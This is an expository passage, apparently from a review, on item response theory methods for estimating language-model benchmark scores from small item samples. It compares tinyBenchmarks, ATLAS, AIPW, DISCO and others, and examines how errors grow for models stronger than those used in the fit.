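R_w is a weighted success rate on the attempted items. To choose those items, Maia Polo and colleagues sort the benchmark into clusters of items with similar fitted parameters and take the item nearest the centre of each cluster. Its weight is the share of the benchmark's items that belong to its cluster. The mixing weight λ depends on which of the two estimates is likely to be worse:

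λ = b² / (V/n + b²)

V is the variance of a model's results across items, so V/n measures the chance error in a random sample. For items chosen by clustering, the researchers divide V by 4, which assumes that clustering halves the standard error. The other quantity, b, is the typical error of the curves. To estimate b, the researchers split the source models into two groups and fit the curves to one group. For each model in the other group, they estimate its ability from half the items, predict its score on the other half, and average the absolute errors across models.

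Suppose the clusters in the example have equal weights, so R_w is 62%. With V = 0.22 and b = 0.02, λ is about 0.42 and the gp-IRT score is 64.3%. If b were 0.05, λ would be 0.82, and the score would depend mostly on the observed success rate.

Maia Polo and colleagues found that the mixture always matched or beat the success rate alone. But b comes entirely from the source models, so if the target model departs from the curves more than they did, b will be too small and the formula will rely too heavily on the curves. The mixture also corrects only the total and leaves each item's probability unchanged, so an accurate gp-IRT score is weaker evidence for the curves than an accurate p-IRT score.

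### How close the predicted scores come

The largest test of tinyBenchmarks used 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that then combined six benchmarks with about 29,000 items. Three-quarters of the models were source models and the rest were target models, split at random in one version and by date in another. With 100 items per benchmark, the best methods estimated benchmark scores with an average error of about 2 points. On MMLU, the error stayed within 4 points for all but one of 99 randomly chosen target models, and that one was an extremely weak model. Average errors were similar on AlpacaEval 2.0, with 100 models, and on HELM Lite, with only 30, where the researchers also tried holding out all the models from one developer together.

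The curves usefully reduce the number of items needed to test a model. On MMLU with a random split, plain random sampling needed more than 400 items to match gp-IRT with 100, and on AlpacaEval it needed 200.

Splitting the models by date made little difference, but the newest quarter of the leaderboard models covered only about three weeks of releases. When the researchers used the oldest quarter to predict the other three-quarters, which covered about three months of releases, the errors were still similar. Many of those models were probably close relatives. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* notes that most models on a later version of this leaderboard are adaptations of a few base models. The error may therefore be larger than 2 points for a model with no relatives among those used to fit the curves.

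A second shortened benchmark, metabench, followed in 2025. Kipnis and colleagues fitted it on about 5,000 leaderboard entries, including many variants of the same models, and selected items by how much information they give about ability. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared it with tinyBenchmarks and with their own adaptive test, ATLAS. They randomly split more than 3,000 leaderboard models into two groups with a similar spread of ability, then fitted three-parameter curves on 90% of the models and tested on the other 10%.

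ATLAS starts with an ability estimate of 0 and updates it after each answer. It picks the next item at random from the five most informative at the current estimate. It stops when the standard error of the estimate falls below a chosen limit, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. The table gives the average error of the p-IRT score, in percentage points, on tests of commonsense reasoning (WinoGrande), resistance to common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and everyday inference (HellaSwag).

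| Items attempted | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random items | 4.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks, 97 to 100 items | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| metabench, primary version, 93 to 154 items | 5.4 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| metabench, secondary version, 58 to 136 items | 5.1 | 2.1 | 11.5 |
| ATLAS, standard error 0.1, average of 41 to 70 items | 4.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| ATLAS, standard error 0.3, average of 30 to 32 items | 5.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

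Adaptive selection shortens the test but barely improves the score's accuracy. ATLAS with about 30 items does roughly as well as 100 random items. Metabench's 11.5-point error on HellaSwag suggests that a fixed selection can fail badly even on familiar kinds of model, although a competing method's developers reported these figures.

On WinoGrande, every method in the table did worse than the plain success rate on 100 random items, whose average error would be at most about 4 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because ATLAS had nearly the same error with 32 items as with 70. The curves probably shifted the scores in a consistent direction, which is the problem that gp-IRT tries to limit.

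Li, Tang and colleagues also checked how well the curves fit the recorded responses. The tinyBenchmarks curves fit very badly on all five benchmarks they examined, which they attribute to estimating up to 15 abilities from only 395 models. Part of the measured misfit may come from a numerical problem, since the misfit statistic reaches the hundreds and 0.1 already counts as poor. Even so, the tinyBenchmarks curves predict scores about as well as better-fitting curves do.

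On ARC, a set of science questions, the average score error was 3.2 to 3.4 points with a random split. It rose to 4.4 or 4.5 points when all 321 models of the Mixtral family were held out, and to about the same level when the curves were fitted on models released before May 2024 and tested on later ones. Later models are not always stronger, so the date split only partly tests extrapolation. Still, these modest changes in the models added about a point of error, which is a reason to be cautious about the random-split figures.

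### Scores on tasks the target model has not tried

A short test can also predict scores on tasks that the target model has not attempted at all. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* tests this with 65 models and 109,564 items from 163 tasks. Its curves give each model one general ability, which affects every item, and two more that affect some items more than others. Written out, the probability of success is

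P = σ(a(θ_g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b))

where θ_g is the general ability, θ₁ and θ₂ are the other two, and k₁ and k₂ are an item's weights on them.

In the main experiment, the target model attempted items from 16 tasks, and the curves predicted its average score on 112 others. The method chose each new item to minimize the uncertainty of those predictions. The average error fell below 7 points after 16 items and below 6 after 128. When the method also considered how many tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write) each item required, the target model needed about 22,000 tokens to reach an error of 7 points, compared with 141,000 otherwise.

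The 112 tasks were new only to the target model. The source models had already attempted them, and their responses helped to fit the curves, so every task had an estimated difficulty. The experiment therefore does not show how well the curves predict success on tasks that no model has attempted.

Part of the remaining error is also unavoidable because the researchers score each task on only 128 items. If a model's true success rate on a task is 70%, a forecast of exactly 70% would still miss the measured rate by about 3 points on average. The error of just under 6 points is therefore closer to the minimum than it looks.

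A simpler version of the experiment shows more clearly what the curves contribute. The target model attempts some items from a single task, and each method predicts its score on other items from the same task. The baseline is the target model's own success rate, pulled towards the source models' average when there are few results.

| Method | Error after 16 items (points) | Error after 128 items (points) |
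|---|---|---|
| Adjusted success rate | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Rasch curves | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 2PL curves | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Curves with several abilities | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The curves help most when the target model has attempted few items, and most of the advantage is gone by 128 items. Estimating several abilities per model instead of one improves predictions when the short test and the predicted scores come from different tasks, especially for specialized models, but not within a single task. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a model tuned for mathematics, was the hardest to predict from 16 items, and allowing several abilities reduced the prediction error considerably.

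The 65 models exclude those that reason at length before answering. A small trial with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no clear loss of accuracy.

All of these figures are errors in average scores over a task, and the paper's main results don't check the probabilities for single items.

### Errors in ability and in rankings

Some studies judge a short test by how accurately it estimates ability. With a standard-error limit of 0.1, ATLAS had an average error of 0.064 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.103 for 100 random items. On HellaSwag, the average error was 0.157 for ATLAS and 0.240 for random items. These errors are small for most purposes. For example, on an item with discrimination 2, overestimating ability by 0.16 raises the predicted chance of success from 50% to 58%.

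However, Li, Tang and colleagues compare their ability estimates with estimates from all of a model's responses, made using the same curves, because they have no independent measure of ability. If the curves are wrong, both estimates can be wrong in the same way and still agree.

Even in this comparison, the standard errors may be too small. If a standard error of 0.1 were accurate, the average absolute error would be about 0.08. The error on TruthfulQA was consistent with that, but the errors on HellaSwag and WinoGrande were about twice as large. A few models with very large errors may account for some of the difference. Overestimated discrimination, which Fink and colleagues warn about, is another likely cause, because it would make an adaptive test stop too early.

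Other studies measure whether a short test puts models in the right order. Hofmann and colleagues tested six language models, saved at 61 to 94 points during training, and fitted the curves without those models or their close relatives. They ranked the saved versions using items from one benchmark and compared this with the ranking by accuracy on another benchmark for the same skill. With 10 random items, ranking by success rate was off by 20.0 places on average. Using the curves to estimate ability from random items reduced the error to 14.1 places, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the three methods were nearly equal, at 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3 places.

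Adaptive selection also made results steadier from one saved version of a model to the next. With 100 items, the fluctuation was 6.1 on the paper's scale, compared with 19.8 for random items and 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks. This steadiness helps a developer judge whether recent training improved the model. But the 2,802 combinations of saved version and benchmark come from six training runs, a small sample of models.

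Rankings by ability can also be more consistent than rankings by accuracy. When Li, Tang and colleagues split the WinoGrande items into random halves, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.943 for accuracy and 0.981 for ability (1 would mean the same order). Between GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the elementary mathematics part of MMLU, the correlation was 0.504 for accuracy and 0.738 for ability. This is evidence that the curves capture a skill that both tests share, but not that the probabilities they predict are correct.

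Two studies apply these methods to safety benchmarks, where a pass often means the model refused a harmful request. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. They held out 10 models at random and repeated this 70 to 100 times. On every benchmark where the adaptive test could reach a rank correlation above 0.90, it did so with at least 80% fewer items.

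With only ten models, a correlation of 0.90 is not a very strict standard. If the short test swapped the first model with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every model would be in the wrong place and the correlation would still be 0.94. The models can also be hard to tell apart. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 models behaved safely on more than 95% of the items, so the order of those 67 depends on at most 50 items for each model.

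Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured score error as well as rankings, using 20 random splits of their models. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover the full score on several of their eight benchmarks. They estimated the full score from the short-test score and estimated ability, using a separate regression fitted on the source models, rather than by averaging predicted probabilities. This regression can correct for faulty curves, as long as the faults affect the source and target models alike. The result is therefore good evidence that the curves are useful for finding informative items, but it doesn't test the probabilities they assign.

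### Calibration on single items

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) do test the probabilities in *DualEval*. They collected results from 18 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on benchmark items in coding, mathematics and specialist knowledge. Every model answered every item once. The researchers fitted 2PL curves to these passes and failures together with ratings of the models' answers to open-ended questions. The ratings came from a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer.

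Calibration was tested by fitting the curves to a random 80% of the benchmark results and predicting the other 20%. The expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over three random splits, was 0.04 to 0.07 depending on the subject, which means that predicted probabilities differed from observed success rates by about 4 to 7 percentage points on average.

That is a good result, and the true miscalibration may be even smaller. The coding set covers 300 benchmark items and 18 models, so a fifth of its cells is about 1,080 results. Sampling noise alone would give even a perfectly calibrated predictor an ECE of about 0.03 if those results were split into ten equal groups and the predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 1. But the ECE pools all 18 models, so predictions that are too high for one model can cancel out predictions that are too low for another.

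The paper also reports an ECE of 0.01 to 0.03 for predicting which of two open-ended answers is better. It compares these predictions with preference probabilities derived from the reward model's ratings, so the lower ECE is not evidence about task success.

The main limitation is that none of the 18 models was new to the fit. When the researchers hid a fifth of a model's coding results, the fit still included about 240 of its benchmark results and most of its ratings on 300 open-ended questions.

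With that much data, the fit can estimate ability precisely, which matters most for items with steep curves. One coding problem in the paper, "Stone XOR", has a fitted discrimination of 72.7. Only five of the 18 models solved it, and they were among the strongest, so its fitted curve is nearly a step. Resampling the coding items gave a typical standard error of 0.04 for a model's ability. On this item, an error of that size changes the predicted log-odds of success by 2.9, enough to move a 50% chance to 95% or 5%.

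If a new model has attempted only 50 items, the estimate of its ability would have a larger error. Predictions of its success on items with steep curves could then easily be confident and wrong, unless the analyst averages over the uncertainty in its ability. Hiding random cells in the response matrix barely tests this source of error and doesn't test extrapolation at all.

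## Models stronger than any in the fit

The previous section reported benchmark-score errors of a few points for target models about as strong as some of the source models. A new frontier model is stronger than all the source models, and its score is usually the one people most want to predict. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt compared 11 ways of estimating a full benchmark score from 50 attempted items, first for target models similar to the source models and then for target models that outscored them all.

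### The same methods on two splits

The 19 benchmarks in this comparison have between 277 and 50,000 items. Six come from HELM Lite, with results for 83 models, and seven come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with results for 448 models. Five are language-understanding tests from GLUE, an older collection, with results for 87 models. The last is ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with results for 110 vision models.

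The first test used the random split described earlier, with a quarter of the models as targets. For the split by strength, the researchers ranked the models by full benchmark score. They used the weakest 50% as source models and the strongest 30% as targets, and left out the 20% in between. The table shows the average error in benchmark score, in percentage points.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Similar targets, 200 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 100 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
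|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The first method reports the target's success rate on randomly chosen items. It does not use the source models, so the choice of split hardly affects it, and its error is about what chance alone would produce. All the other methods in the table have lower errors than it does on similar targets, but only AIPW, explained below, has a lower error on stronger targets. Five of the six methods not shown had errors between 8 and 17 points on stronger targets with 50 items. The sixth, a weighted success rate on items chosen by clustering, had an error of 5.6 points.

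### Why IRT loses less than regression

The regression in the table predicts a model's full score from its results on 50 random items. The analyst fits it on the source models by ridge regression, which penalizes large weights and so pulls predictions towards the average source model. As an invented example, suppose the source models average 45% and the regression captures 60% of any model's distance from that average. It predicts 48% for a target with a true score of 50%, an error of 2 points, and 63% for a target with a true score of 75%, an error of 12 points. The regression can therefore be accurate among the source models and inaccurate for stronger ones. Using more items helps little, because the weights still come from weaker models.

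IRT also takes its item curves from the source models, but it estimates the target's ability from the target's own passes and failures, so the estimate can be higher than any source model's ability. Rasch predictions for the attempted items add up to the number the target solved, so the curves only adjust for whether those items were easier or harder than the rest. This probably explains why p-IRT's error rose by less than 2 points while the regression's rose by more than 10.

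The same adjustment probably explains why IRT loses its advantage over a random sample. When the target is similar to the source models, the fitted difficulties indicate fairly well whether it got an easy or a hard set of items. When the target is stronger, the important differences are among the items that most source models failed, and the source models' results contain little information about those differences. The adjustment can then add more error than it removes.

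The curves in p-IRT also offer less protection than Rasch curves because their discrimination can vary. Steeper items count for more in the ability estimate, so the predicted total on the attempted items may not match the actual total.

With more items, the curves become less useful on stronger targets. Averaged over the benchmarks, p-IRT's error was 16% larger than the random sample's with 50 items and 40% larger with 200. For gp-IRT, the error was 5% larger with 50 items and 17% larger with 200. Extra items reduce the chance error in a success rate, but they don't correct item curves fitted on weaker models. On similar targets, p-IRT's advantage over the random sample grew from 25% to 36%.

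### Starting from the target's own success rate

AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting, a statistical method from the 1990s that Zhang and colleagues adapted to benchmarks. For each target model, the analyst fits a small regression that predicts its result on an item from the source models' results on the same item. The fit uses only the items that the target has attempted. The regression then gives a prediction for every item in the benchmark, and the estimated score is

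AIPW score = R + (1 − n/N) × (Ḡ_rest − Ḡ_tried)

R is the target's success rate on the n attempted items, and N is the number of items in the benchmark. Ḡ_tried is the average prediction for the attempted items, and Ḡ_rest is the average for the others. Suppose a model solves 31 of 50 random items from a 1,000-item benchmark, so R is 0.62. If the predictions average 0.60 on the attempted items and 0.64 on the rest, the sample was probably a little harder than the full benchmark. The estimate is then 0.62 + 0.95 × 0.04, or about 0.658.

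The predictions affect the estimate only through the difference between the two averages, so if every prediction were 0.2 too low, the estimate would be the same. Even if the predictions were meaningless, the two averages would differ only by chance, because the attempted items are a random sample. As the target attempts more items, that difference shrinks towards zero and R approaches the true score. The AIPW score therefore approaches the true score too, however bad the regression is, which makes it a consistent estimator. This argument depends on random selection, so it would fail for items picked by an adaptive test unless the analyst knew each item's chance of selection and corrected for it.

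A bad regression does make AIPW less useful, though. Let ρ be the correlation, across items, between the regression's predictions and the target's actual results. AIPW can remove a share of the random sample's variance of up to

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

When n is small compared with N, a correlation of 0.72 would reduce the typical error by about 30%, and a correlation of 0.49 by about 13%. Zhang and colleagues measured average reductions close to these with 50 items, 30.4% on similar targets and 12.6% on stronger ones. A fall in correlation of that size would be unsurprising, because if nearly all the source models fail an item, their results give little indication of whether a stronger model will solve it. Even so, AIPW beat the random sample on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with stronger targets.

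With 200 items, the reduction on stronger target models was only 2.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the n/N term, but that can't be the whole explanation, because on a 1,000-item benchmark, going from 50 to 200 items lowers the maximum share by only about an eighth. The term matters more on the smallest benchmarks, where 200 items are most of the test.

Running more items is often the simpler remedy. On stronger targets, a random sample of 100 items had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. On similar targets, Zhang and colleagues' averages show an error of 2.9 points for regression on 50 items and 3.3 for a random sample of 100. These averages don't support their statement that doubling the random sample beats every other method on similar targets too.

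In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao tested on the strongest 30% of models and found much the same ranking. AIPW did best, gp-IRT deteriorated less than the other methods, and a random sample beat everything except AIPW. Their pass-or-fail results come from two of the leaderboards that Zhang and colleagues used, so this is more a check on the analysis than evidence from new models.

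Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, are more optimistic. They tested on the ten strongest models, discarded the next 20% to create a gap, and concluded that several methods reliably beat a random sample. Their own method groups together items on which the source models had identical results and estimates the target's success rate in each group. When many items fall into the same groups, the estimated score is

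R + Σ (N_b/N − n_b/n) μ_b

where N_b is the number of items in group b, n_b is the number of those that the target attempted, and μ_b is its estimated success rate in that group. Like AIPW, this starts from the target's own success rate and corrects for an unrepresentative sample.

BayesAME therefore suggests that results from weaker models can improve the estimate for a stronger one, but it contains no item curves, so its success doesn't show that such curves extend beyond the fitted range. Cordero Encinar and colleagues also found that their estimates improved greatly when they replaced passes and failures with the probability a model gave to the correct answer, and this change may partly explain their better results.

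### How errors grow with distance

Prediction accuracy can depend on how much stronger the target is than the source models. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used only source models with accuracy below 80%. The regression still beat a random sample for targets close to that range, but it did much worse for more accurate ones.

They also measured how similar each target was to the source models. For a pair of models, they count the share of items that both pass or both fail, A, and compare it with the share expected by chance, E, given the two models' scores:

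similarity = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Two models with scores of 80% and 60% would agree on 56% of items by chance. If they agree on 70%, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.56)/0.44, or about 0.32. A target's overall similarity is the average of its similarities to all the source models.

Scores near 0% or 100% are easier to estimate from a sample, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers divided each target's error by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its true score. Less similar targets still tended to have larger errors under almost every method except random sampling. For the regression on a random sample, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. A correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation, so low similarity is a reason for caution but isn't enough to predict how large the error will be.

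AIPW showed the same tendency. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images had a lower average error than a random sample of 100, but the random sample was more accurate for the least similar targets.

### Newer models are not always stronger

Results are more encouraging when the models are split by release date. Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, consider the split by strength an artificial stress test and prefer to predict newer models from older ones. Their method selects the items on which the source models disagree most and records the target model's probabilities for the answer options. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then predicts the full score from those probabilities, without using item curves.

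The researchers split the leaderboard models by date into 385 older and 40 newer models. In each of five runs, they drew 346 source models from the older group and 36 target models from the newer group. The table shows the average error on MMLU with 100 attempted items.

| Method | How the items were chosen | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | At random | 2.85 |
| gp-IRT | At random | 2.42 |
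| gp-IRT | By clustering the source models' results | 1.93 |
| gp-IRT | By clustering the fitted item parameters | 3.13 |
| DISCO | By disagreement among the source models | 1.25 |

On DISCO's split by date, the best version of gp-IRT had an error about a third lower than the random sample's. With the same number of items, Zhang and colleagues found gp-IRT about a third better than a random sample on similar targets and 5% worse on stronger ones. DISCO's split therefore looks much like a random split. The random sample's error had a standard deviation of 0.85 points between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

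Choosing items by their fitted parameters gave the worst result. It did even more harm on ARC in a separate experiment with one fixed date split, where gp-IRT had an error of 4.55 points with items chosen this way and 2.22 with random items. This version uses the fitted parameters both to choose the items and to predict the score, so errors in the parameters may affect it more.

A further experiment by Rubinstein and colleagues largely reconciles the two studies, which seem to conflict. They compared DISCO with a random sample on MMLU under four splits. This time they report how well each method ranked the targets, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

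| Target models | Source models | Rank correlation, random sample | Rank correlation, DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenth model | All others | 0.921 | 0.986 |
| Newest 10% | All others | 0.916 | 0.987 |
| Strongest 10% | All others | 0.898 | 0.981 |
| Strongest 30% | Weakest 50% | 0.874 | 0.892 |

In the third split, the weakest target scored only 0.07 points above the strongest source model, and DISCO kept its advantage. In the last split, which copies the design of Zhang and colleagues, that gap was 8.18 points and the advantage nearly disappeared. DISCO's advantage therefore depended more on the size of the gap than on whether the targets were stronger. The same may well be true of gp-IRT, which this experiment didn't include.

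The choice of benchmarks might explain part of the difference between the gp-IRT results, since the DISCO figures come from MMLU alone and those of Zhang and colleagues are averages over 19 benchmarks. The number of attempted items doesn't explain the difference, because both studies report errors with 100 items. Separating the effect of the benchmarks from that of the split would require running gp-IRT on both kinds of split with the same models and benchmark.

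Rubinstein and colleagues argue that a large gap between a new model and the source models is unrealistic, because early versions of a new model are often worse than the best existing ones and an occasional full evaluation can bring the source models up to date. This is reasonable for a developer who tests hundreds of versions of a model, but less convincing for an outsider predicting the first release of a new generation, or for anyone whose source models come from an old leaderboard.

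IRT can also predict new models poorly for reasons unrelated to their strength. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* holds out all models from the target's developer and gives each model its own random selection of items. With eight items per HELM task, IRT missed the full score by 34 points on average, while the success rate on those items missed it by 9. IRT did worse because the models shared too few items for the fit to put them reliably on one scale. It's worth checking how many items the source models share before blaming a large error on extrapolation.

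### Predicting the scores of new releases

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress to predict how a newly announced model will do on other benchmarks from the handful of scores its developer reports. It works from a table of total scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It isn't an IRT model and has no information about individual items. The main version of the table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the cells contain a score.

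BenchPress converts percentage scores to log-odds, rescales each column, and predicts a missing score as

overall level + model offset + benchmark offset + correction

It then converts the result back to the original scale. The offsets work roughly like ability and difficulty in a Rasch curve, with a whole benchmark in place of an item. The correction adds two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark, so a model can be better at coding benchmarks, for example, than its offset implies.

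The release-date test described earlier had 27 target models. The median error was 9.2 points with one of the target's own scores revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

Counting revealed scores as errors of zero lowers the last figure most. The average model in the table has 31 scores. If ten of them are revealed, the median of its 31 errors is only the sixth smallest of the 21 errors on scores that BenchPress predicted. With one revealed score this effect is negligible, so 9.2 points is a fair summary of that case. But it is a median, which large misses barely affect, so it isn't comparable with the average errors in the tables above.

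Other experiments with BenchPress also suggest that predictions are worse for models further from the source models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided the models into thirds by release date and predicted the newest third's scores after revealing three scores for each model. Predictions were better when the fit used the middle third than when it used the oldest. Errors also rose when they removed models whose scores closely tracked the target's. Removing models from the target's developer had a weaker effect that didn't meet their threshold for significance, so a similar pattern of scores seems to matter more than a shared developer.

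In one test, higher-scoring models were easier to predict, but this may not hold for a model stronger than any in the fit. The test hid half of a model's scores and left all the other models in the table, including later and stronger ones. Most of the high-scoring models therefore had equally strong models in the fit, which a new frontier model would lack.

### How old the source models are

All of these studies used source models well below the frontier of late 2026. The studies don't place those models on a common scale with today's, so the gap is easiest to state as a length of time.

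DISCO's 424 language models have between 1.3 billion and 72 billion parameters. The source models in its fixed date split all came out before January 13, 2024. The targets were probably not much newer, because DISCO builds on the tinyBenchmarks data, whose newest models came out within a few weeks of each other.

Zhang and colleagues published their study in mid-2025, so even their strongest target models are at least a year and a half old. Their source models were the weaker half of each collection. Some of their models are image classifiers or come from the GLUE collection, which is very different from the tests that developers now use for frontier models.

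BenchPress uses much more recent models. The targets in its release test range from models released after DeepSeek-R1, in early 2025, to GPT-5.1, released about a year ago. Zeng and Papailiopoulos already had scores for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in their May 2026 table, which they updated again in August, so an analyst could start from more recent models than the release test did. This is harder with item curves because they require results on individual items, and most developers publish only totals.

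No test covers a gap of two or three years. The largest stated gap is 8 points, in DISCO's split by strength, and it was already enough to remove most of the method's advantage.

### Total scores, not single tasks

Every result so far in this section concerns total scores or rankings. Checking the predicted probability that a stronger model will solve a particular task requires a different test, such as a reliability diagram for target models above the fitted range. No published study appears to include one for item curves, though several come close.

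*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* predicts results on individual items, but it splits the models at random. DualEval, described in the previous section, measures calibration directly, but only for models included in the fit. DISCO also reports an expected calibration error, but this measures whether a target model's confidence in its own answers matches its accuracy, not whether item curves give correct probabilities.

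*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has the most up-to-date design. It uses seven or eight models from one half-year as a reference for eight target models from the next, with targets from late 2025 and early 2026. It excludes the items that the three most capable reference models all solved and uses IRT to measure the targets' ability on the remaining items, holding item difficulties fixed from one half-year to the next. However, this fit includes the targets' own results on the remaining items. The main experiments test whether a model's ability can be inferred from the way it solves the easier tasks. IRT therefore supplies the ability estimate that the experiments try to predict, and the study doesn't check IRT's predicted probabilities of success against new results.

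The errors in total scores give a minimum for the miscalibration. For any one model, the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between its average predicted probability and its actual success rate. With 50 attempted items, p-IRT's estimates of stronger models' full scores were off by 5.1 points on average. The attempted items add no error to these estimates, so the average probability on the remaining items was off by slightly more than 5.1 points. The ECE on those items, calculated separately for each stronger model, would therefore average more than 5 points. It could be much higher, because errors on single items can cancel in the total.

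## Items that every model solves, or none

Much of the trouble in predicting how stronger models will do comes from items that all or none of the models solve. The results can't show how able a target model is if it solves nearly every item, or how hard an item is if no source model solved it. The fitting software usually returns an estimate in both cases, but that estimate comes mostly from assumptions built into the fit.

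### What a perfect score leaves open

Suppose a model solves all 100 items of a test, and every item has a Rasch curve with difficulty 0. If the model's ability is θ, the probability of this result is σ(θ)^100. That is 0.51 at an ability of 5, 0.91 at 7 and 0.995 at 10. The probability keeps rising with ability, so no finite ability maximizes it. The same is true for any mix of difficulties and positive discriminations.

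A single failure makes the estimate finite but still imprecise, because the information from each item, a²P(1 − P), is small when success is nearly certain. Lee and Jo (2026) show in *Microstate Response Model* that this formula holds for a wide family of curves if a is the slope of the log-odds at the model's ability. With a = 1, an item contributes 0.25 when P is 0.5, but only 0.0099 when P is 0.99. A hundred items therefore give a standard error of 0.2 for a model that solves half of them and about 1 for a model that solves 99%. The stronger model would need about 2,500 such items to reach a standard error of 0.2.

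With so little information in the responses, the prior largely determines the ability estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and report the most probable ability given the prior and the responses. The table shows the estimates for the 100-item test under this prior and under one twice as wide.

| Items solved | No prior | Prior with standard deviation 1 | Prior with standard deviation 2 |
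|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.20 | 1.99 | 2.14 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 3.14 | 3.90 |
| 100 | No finite estimate | 3.36 | 4.48 |

The choice of prior hardly matters when a model solves 90 items, but at 99 the narrower prior lowers the ability estimate by about 1.5. At 100, the estimate depends entirely on the prior and the number of items, so a model of ability 6 and a model of ability 10 would both get an estimate of 3.36.

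This prior assumes the target model is typical of the source population, which is reasonable for another leaderboard model but not for a new frontier model. For a frontier model, it makes predictions on harder items too low. If the model's true ability is 6, its chance of solving an item of difficulty 5 is 0.73, but an ability estimate of 3.36 gives 0.16. Averaging over the uncertainty in ability raises this only to just under 0.2, because the prior also limits how far that uncertainty extends upwards.

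Hofmann and colleagues suggest that ability estimates could delay saturation, because they capture differences between strong models on hard items better than accuracy does. The ability scale stretches the top of the range. In the example without a prior, solving 99 items instead of 98 raises the estimate by 0.7, while solving 51 instead of 50 raises it by 0.04. But the standard errors at 98 and 99 are between 0.7 and 1, so the scale magnifies differences due to chance as much as differences in skill. Ability estimates can delay saturation only as long as some strong models still fail some items.

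Benchmarks that give partial credit need a different fix for the same problem. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 820 problems with scores between 0 and 1, and fits a version of the 2PL to the log-odds of each score. The log-odds of a perfect score are infinite, so the paper first replaces each score p with 0.998p + 0.001. A perfect score then becomes 0.999, with log-odds of 6.9. An adjustment a tenth as large would have made the log-odds 9.2. The adjustment keeps the estimates finite but doesn't add the missing information. The paper's formula for the standard error also doesn't depend on the score, so the standard error stays small even for a model at the ceiling.

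### An item that no source model solved

The difficulty of an unsolved item has the same problem in reverse. Suppose 40 source models, all with ability 0, fail an item with a Rasch curve. If its difficulty is b, each model fails with probability σ(b), so all 40 fail with probability σ(b)^40. That probability is 0.48 for a difficulty of 4 and 0.91 for a difficulty of 6. The failures are less than twice as likely at the higher difficulty, which is very weak evidence.

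A new model of ability 5 has a predicted chance of success of σ(1), or 0.73, if the difficulty is 4, and σ(−1), or 0.27, if the difficulty is 6. The response table cannot show which forecast is better.

When all 40 models fail an item, the probability of that result keeps rising as the item's assumed difficulty increases, so the maximum likelihood estimate of difficulty is infinite. This gives every future model a zero chance of success. A normal prior centred on 0 keeps the estimate finite, but the forecast then depends on the prior's width.

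| Prior on difficulty | Estimated difficulty | Predicted chance of success at ability 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 2.65 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation 2 | 3.73 | 0.78 |
| Standard deviation 3 | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| None | Infinite | 0 |

Many fits use the narrowest of these priors by default, and here it produces the most confident forecast, 0.91. An analyst could easily mistake that number for a finding about the item.

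Adding a few strong models to the table helps more than adding many weak ones. If five source models of ability 3 had failed the item, the likelihood of those failures would be 0.21 at a difficulty of 4 and 0.78 at a difficulty of 6. Those five failures would distinguish the two difficulties better than the original 40 do.

The 2PL also can't estimate the discrimination of an item that no model solves. On a multiple-choice item with four options, 40 models guessing at random would all miss the correct answer only about once in 100,000 times. When all 40 do miss it, a tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key is a better explanation than extreme difficulty.

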